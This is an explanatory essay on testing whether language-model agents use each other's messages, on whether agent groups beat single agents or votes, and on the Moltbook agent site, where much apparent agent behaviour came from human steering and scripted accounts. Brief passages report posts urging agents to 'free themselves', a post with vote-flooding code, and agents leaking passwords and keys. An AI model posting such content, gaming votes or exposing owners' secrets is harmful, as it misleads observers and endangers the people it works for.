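Lowe and colleagues tested whether the receiver was listening by holding the situation fixed, substituting each possible message in turn and recording how the receiver's choice of action changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made almost no difference.

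Measuring the mutual information between one agent's messages and the other's actions is less reliable. Suppose the first agent truthfully announces its move and the second always picks the best reply. As with exclusive-or, the best reply depends on both inputs, here the announcement and the payoff table. Over many random tables, each announcement leads to each reply equally often, so the mutual information is zero even though the second agent always uses the announcement.

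The same test works for language-model agents. Suppose a bug-fixing agent reads "I'm taking bug 12" and then chooses its own bug. The tester saves the agent's state just before it reads the message, then reruns the choice 100 times with that message and 100 times with "I'm taking bug 30". If the agent picks bug 12 in 2 runs with the first message and 40 with the second, the message affects its choice. If it picks bug 12 equally often with both, the message had no effect on that choice, even if it was accurate. A rewording with the same meaning is a good extra control, because any change of wording can shift a model's choices.

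### Groups against one agent

Even a group whose agents use one another's messages may not be worth running. It has to outperform a single agent at the same cost, or several independent agents whose answers a program combines by vote.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using up to nine models. In the independent design, the agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their outputs. In the decentralised design, they debated as equals, and in the centralised design, they worked under a coordinator. The hybrid design combined debate with a coordinator.

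| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Change across the four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial research | 0.349 | 0.631, centralised | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 0.318 | 0.347, decentralised | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664, decentralised | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350, independent | −19% to +2% |
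| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 0.522 | 0.511, hybrid | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346, hybrid | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, so the kind of task mattered far more than whether agents worked in a group. Financial research splits into parts, such as news and company filings, that agents can study in parallel. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object, while a centralised group assigned one agent to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

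Kim and colleagues gave each side the same maximum number of reasoning steps, but they report that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, and that the centralised design used almost four times as many. The independent design also had no voting step. The finance result is large and probably useful to anyone doing that work, but it doesn't show that a coordinated group beats independent agents that use the same number of tokens.

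### Equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela) is the most direct comparison from 2026 between a single agent and groups of agents. Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning and before it answers. Answering each question required several linked facts. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

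| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Best of the five group designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.423 |

The groups won only at the smallest limit, and Tran and Kiela discount that result because the limit allows too few tokens for useful reasoning. The single agent's lead was largest at 1,000 tokens and almost gone at 10,000. The single agent often used fewer tokens than the groups, since the limits were only upper bounds.

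Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. The messages that agents pass on are extracts from what a single agent would have in front of it, so they can't contain more information about the answer. A single agent that made perfect use of its material could therefore never do worse than a group. Real models use long or confusing material imperfectly, so a group may still help. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, a group that worked in steps did better than the single agent.

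These experiments cover only text questions, with no tools. Two other comparisons also found little benefit from groups. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that debate gained 9.67 points on one programming benchmark but lost 1.96 points over all ten benchmarks, while using 1.39 times as many tokens. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team scored 0.015 higher than a single agent at 1.8 times the cost, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

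### Groups against a vote

A fair vote needs as many independent answers as the group's tokens would buy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for a debate in which every agent reads the others' latest answers before each new round:

answers for the same tokens = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of one answer's total tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, this gives 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 23 answers. A vote over five answers, one per agent, would use far too little compute for a fair comparison.

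Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. In 74% of 474 comparisons, the group of agents did no better than a vote or another matched baseline. In 123 cases a group had beaten a single quick answer, but in 53 of those it was no longer ahead when compared with several sampled answers. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so 74% isn't a fair estimate for the whole field.

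In a new experiment, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right, while a vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the noise. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Agreement after a debate is therefore a much weaker sign that an answer is right than agreement among independent answers.

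Another experiment was designed so that five agents would have to share information to identify the right candidate out of four. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other facts that favoured the right one.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote over 30 independent answers, with about the same tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
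| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |

The debaters did worse than random choice, although a comparison with the vote alone would suggest that coordination had helped a great deal. Their messages certainly influenced one another. When an agent and its four colleagues all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4% of the time, compared with 63% when its colleagues' messages came from other questions. Because the agents seldom shared all the facts they held, this influence mostly kept them on the wrong answer. A stronger model might share more facts.

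### When teams do better

The best evidence that working in groups helps comes from long tasks in which a program can score every attempt, such as writing fast code for graphics processors. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked for 12 hours each, either alone or in teams of ten that shared a forum and had no manager. On a machine-learning task, the average team scored 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1 on average. Both used ten agents for the same time, so the difference came from what the agents shared. Teams of ten won this comparison on eight of the 12 tasks. With 100 agents, the best of ten separate teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks.

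The benefit did not keep growing as teams got larger. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. On all four, it scored below the best of ten teams of ten, and on two it also scored below the best of 100 independent agents. The researchers ran only one to five teams of each larger size, so the exact differences are uncertain. They attribute the weaker results to copying, which spreads a good solution quickly in a small team but makes a large team settle on a single approach too early.

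A group can be coordinated and still perform worse than its members would alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, so the agents were more tightly coordinated by design. On all three tasks reported, the managed teams did worse than the same number of independent agents, partly because the workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

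## Detecting human steering on an open agent platform: Moltbook

On an open platform, strangers run the agents on their own machines, so an outside tester can see only the agents' posts and cannot rerun the group. The best-documented example is Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents can post, comment and vote in its topic communities, called submolts, but people can watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs a language model on a schedule and lets it act online.

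Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that had founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, discussed a private language and declared humanity obsolete. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was amazed at first but soon called the site "a dumpster fire". Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site.

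Some of the evidence was false. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. The religion did exist on the site, and according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, one user said that his agent had invented it while he slept. That may be true, but an agent can also follow instructions that its owner wrote before going to sleep.

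### The people behind the accounts

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 accounts per owner. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If the total includes those, the average for everyone else falls to about 59. Most accounts were also inactive. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 that posted or commented in the site's first eight months.

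Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could publish as one with a simple web request. Until 1 February, outsiders could also edit any post, so posts from before then may not have been written by the named account.

Votes were no more reliable, so a high score is poor evidence that agents agreed with a post. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classed only 0.47% of posts from the first nine days as hostile to humans and 9.9% as friendly. Yet the four highest-scoring posts, with titles such as "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening to Autonomy", each had between 586,000 and 731,000 upvotes, although the dataset contained only 27,269 agents. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once.

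### Timing as a fingerprint

*The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, uses the agents' schedule to work out which accounts people were steering. Moltbook's instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

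coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Here are two invented accounts that each post five times in 16 hours:

| | Times of posts, in hours | Gaps | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0, 4, 8.5, 12, 16 | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Account B | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 16 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

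The coefficient can distinguish the accounts even though a count of posts can't. Ning Li treats accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided. Li excludes comments because agents can respond at once when someone mentions them.

Over the site's first fourteen days, 55,932 accounts were active, and 9,838 of them had the five posts that the method needs to classify an account. The other 82% posted too little. Of the classified accounts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between.

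### Other causes of irregular timing

*Autoreflection* (2026) agrees that a very regular posting rhythm points to automation but argues that an irregular one doesn't prove a person was involved. An agent can run at irregular times because another program triggered it, the site limited its requests and it tried again later, or its owner closed the laptop or ran out of tokens. It can also run and choose not to post.

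The last of these is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of the other times. Its gaps are then multiples of four hours, and in the long run

coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half of its visits has a coefficient of 0.71, and an agent has to post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. Skipped visits alone can't push the coefficient above 1, so they help explain the undecided group but not the irregular one. An account with a coefficient above 1 has bursts of posts or long silences, which can be caused by a person or by a laptop that is off all weekend.

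The cut-offs at 0.5 and 1 are conventions. Ning Li moved the thresholds by 0.1 in each direction and reports that the patterns held, but this doesn't show how often the labels are wrong. Suppose that 80% of steered accounts score above 1, and so do 40% of unsteered ones. If h is the share of accounts that people steer, then

0.8 × h + 0.4 × (1 − h) = 0.548

which makes h 37%, not 55%. Nobody knows the real error rates, because the study had no accounts whose steering was known, as Ning Li acknowledges.

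Without such accounts, the next best check is whether other signs of human involvement agree with the timing. Ning Li compared timing with the content of posts, such as advertising or phrases that report a completed task, and with the owner's profile on X, such as an account with no followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

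Ning Li concludes that the three signals capture independent aspects of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But if all three signals detected human steering even moderately well, they should agree more often than they would by chance. A simpler explanation is that at least one of them doesn't detect it, but we can't tell which from the data.

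### The shutdown

The study therefore relies mainly on an unplanned shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours (Ning Li's figure) and cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% "overall". Ning Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular accounts were the ones people were operating.

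However, every agent needed a person to reconnect it, including those that had run untouched for days. Owners who were watching the site would reconnect their agents first. These owners may also have prompted their agents most, but an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention. The comparison figure is also puzzling, because the irregular share of all classified accounts is given as 54.8% elsewhere in the study.

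The study also uses the shutdown to explain opposite results. It reports that the regular share jumped from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people re-engaged. But scheduled accounts returning first can't support the method if human-run accounts returning first also counts as support for it.

The dates also look wrong. The stated times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart, not 44. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would make the gap 43 hours and 50 minutes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) also supports the earlier date, since it counted nearly 20,000 agents in exchanges on 2 February. The analysis of the restart used 3 February as its dividing line, so its "first six hours" probably began a day late.

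The outage could have created some of the irregularity. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the outage might have 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its coefficient would be 1.44, well into the human-influenced range, even if nobody ever prompted it. Ning Li's account of the calculation doesn't mention excluding the outage. The outage could also help explain why so few accounts looked regular from 30 January to 2 February and so many did afterwards. Recalculating every coefficient without the outage would show whether it had these effects, and the data are public.

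### Six viral stories

Ning Li also searched for the first post on each of six famous themes, checked the timing of posts from the account behind it, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | First account's timing | Fall in share of content | Ning Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
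| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human", a phrase for an agent's owner | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The study emphasises that none of the six stories began with a clearly autonomous account. But it could classify only four of the first accounts, and only 15.3% of all classified accounts are regular. Four classified accounts picked at random would include no regular one 51% of the time (0.847^4), and at least three irregular ones 39% of the time. The timing of the first accounts is therefore almost no evidence about where the stories came from.

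The falls in popularity are no better as evidence. The "my human" theme came from the site's own instructions, yet after the restart it fell further than consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. So a theme can shrink after a restart even if it didn't depend on people prompting it. Advertising also grew, which lowered the share of everything else.

The keyword search may also have missed the real origins. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. People may well have written the famous posts, and the false screenshots make that more plausible, but the timing analysis adds little evidence for this.

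### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

The evidence of coordinated manipulation is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the study's first ten days of data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Of their comments with a readable date, 99.8% came on a single day, 5 February. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this, so a script almost certainly controlled all four accounts. More than one person may have been involved, since the comments were more varied than those of a typical account.

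Three of the four accounts, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, had also published three of the site's four highest-scoring posts. All three posts called for agents to free themselves, so much of what looked like a popular revolt came from accounts in one scripted operation.

Zhang and colleagues looked for shared naming patterns, duplicate text and accounts active at the same times, and found at least one of these signs in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same token-minting message 2,411 times under 136 names. Because activity peaked during North American and European business hours, Zhang and colleagues inferred that people ran most agents interactively. But agents on computers that their owners switch off at night would produce the same peaks.

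### Regular timing shows automation

The four accounts also show why machine-like timing is weak evidence of who controls an account, since a script can post its owner's exact words every four hours. The accounts that Ning Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. One post per four-hour visit would allow only six, so many of them may have run on some other schedule.

Even a real OpenClaw agent running without human intervention follows a good deal of text written by people. Its owner describes its character in a file named SOUL.md. Moltbook supplied another file, SKILL.md, which suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". About 2.5% of posts matched these suggestions, and those posts averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the owner determines what an agent believes and how it communicates,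 though some owners give their agents more freedom than others.

Agents can also rewrite their own SOUL.md if their owners permit it, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions cases in which an agent's personality drifted as a result. An outsider who sees an agent's tone change can't tell whether the agent or its owner edited the file.

### Did the agents adapt to one another?

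Even without knowing who wrote each post, researchers can look for signs that agents learned from one another. Li and colleagues did this with 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments made up to 8 February. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the distance between two lists measures how much the posts differ in content.

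They first compared the earlier and later halves of the posts by each agent with at least ten posts. Most agents' posts changed only modestly and in no common direction, and were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

The next test was whether agents learned from votes. Li and colleagues took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked which group the next ten posts resembled more:

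net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts + decrease in distance from the high-scoring posts

If the next posts are 0.02 further from the unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, net progress is 0.07. The null control was the same calculation with the scores shuffled among the ten posts. The real and shuffled results almost entirely overlapped, with an average near zero, so agents did not write more of what had earned votes.

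The third test concerned contact between agents. When an agent commented on a post, Li and colleagues checked whether its next 20 posts were more similar to that post than its previous 20 had been. For comparison, they did the same calculation for random same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on. Again there was no clear difference.

The researchers also published 45 posts on Moltbook asking for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which didn't agree with each other. The agents with the most influence in the comment network changed from day to day.

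These tests are better designed than the timing study because each of the main ones has a comparison that shows what chance or a change of topic would produce. They also partly avoid the problem of authorship, because if neither agents nor their owners responded to votes, there was no adaptation to attribute to either.

The test of contact covers only a very active minority of agents, probably including many spam accounts, because it needs 40 posts from one agent and the average author wrote about seven or eight in the whole period. Twelve days is also short, and agents could learn whom to answer or trust without changing the subjects they post about. A useful positive control would be to add some agents instructed to imitate their own most popular posts. If the measure didn't detect adaptation in those agents, its failure to find adaptation elsewhere would be weak evidence that none occurred.

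In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of data on 148,000 agents and reached a different conclusion. They measured how closely each agent's posts matched its stated character before and after its most upvoted post. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts matched less closely, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They attribute the change to social reward.

Other causes could produce the same fall. Similarity was already declining, from 0.509 to 0.476 over the first week among agents active for at least that long. On 9 February, 96% of posts were commands for minting a token, and these commands made up 57% of the whole dataset. An agent that began posting them would suddenly stop sounding like its description, whatever votes it had received. Feng and colleagues could test this by removing the minting posts and repeating the comparison around a randomly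 chosen post from each agent. If similarity falls as much around the random post, votes aren't the cause.

### Stable patterns in the crowd

De Marzo and colleagues studied the whole site up to October, covering 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. They found several patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts attract enormous discussions, while most attract very little. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Attention faded in much the same way for posts from each month between February and August, although the number of agents active each week fell to less than a tenth of its peak.

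The one pattern that differed was how upvotes grow with comments. On Reddit, upvotes grow about in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook they grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with twice as many comments has only about 1.7 times as many upvotes. The difference remained after checks for downvotes, the author's reputation and the age of the post.

These results are good evidence that the agents behave predictably as a group. They don't show that agents learned from one another, because the layout of the site could produce much of the pattern. If the feed favours new posts, older ones will get less attention even if every agent comments at random on whatever it sees first. Ning Li found that 86% of first contacts between accounts came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which fits this explanation. Researchers could simulate agents that follow the feed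 and ignore the content of posts. Only the patterns that the simulation fails to reproduce would need another explanation.

Fast replies, for example, can occur without a lively conversation. The median time to a first comment was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data and 34 seconds in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). If 10,000 agents each wake every four hours at random times, about 11 wake every 16 seconds, and only one of them has to comment on the newest post. The discussions that follow are mostly shallow, and Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

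### Records that would settle authorship

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected 61 days of Moltbook data, states that its authors can't determine whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. More posts of the same kind wouldn't help. A platform that wanted outsiders to be able to check would have to keep different records:

| Record | What it would help to settle |
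|---|---|
| The trigger for each post: schedule, mention, another program or a person's message | Whether someone prompted it |
| The owner's instructions and every version of the character, skill and memory files, with the author of each change | Whether the idea came from a person |
| The posts, votes and site suggestions the agent had read | Whether other agents could have influenced it |
| The model and its version | Whether a change in behaviour came from an upgrade |
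| A verified owner for each account, kept private | Whether many accounts belong to one person |
| All edits, outages, key resets and rule changes | Whether a break in the data came from the site |

The site already has some of this information, such as its own outages and the posts it sends to each agent. The first two records are harder to trust because they sit on the owner's computer, where an owner who wants to fake an autonomous agent can falsify them. The company that supplies the language model could help, since it receives the agent's full prompt and returns the text. It could sign a short code calculated from each exchange, which would no longer match if anyone altered the log. An auditor could then ask for the full logs of a random sample of posts and compare them with the codes. An owner who had typed a manifesto and told the agent to publish it would have to reveal that message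 or fail the audit.

Public logs would be a bad idea because agents handle their owners' private data and some have already posted passwords and access keys on Moltbook. Signed codes also don't work for people who run a model on their own hardware, so the site would have to mark those accounts as unverified or host the agents itself.

Even partial records would be useful. With a few hundred verified accounts, some prompted by hand and others left to run on their schedules, researchers could measure how often irregular timing means that a person was involved.
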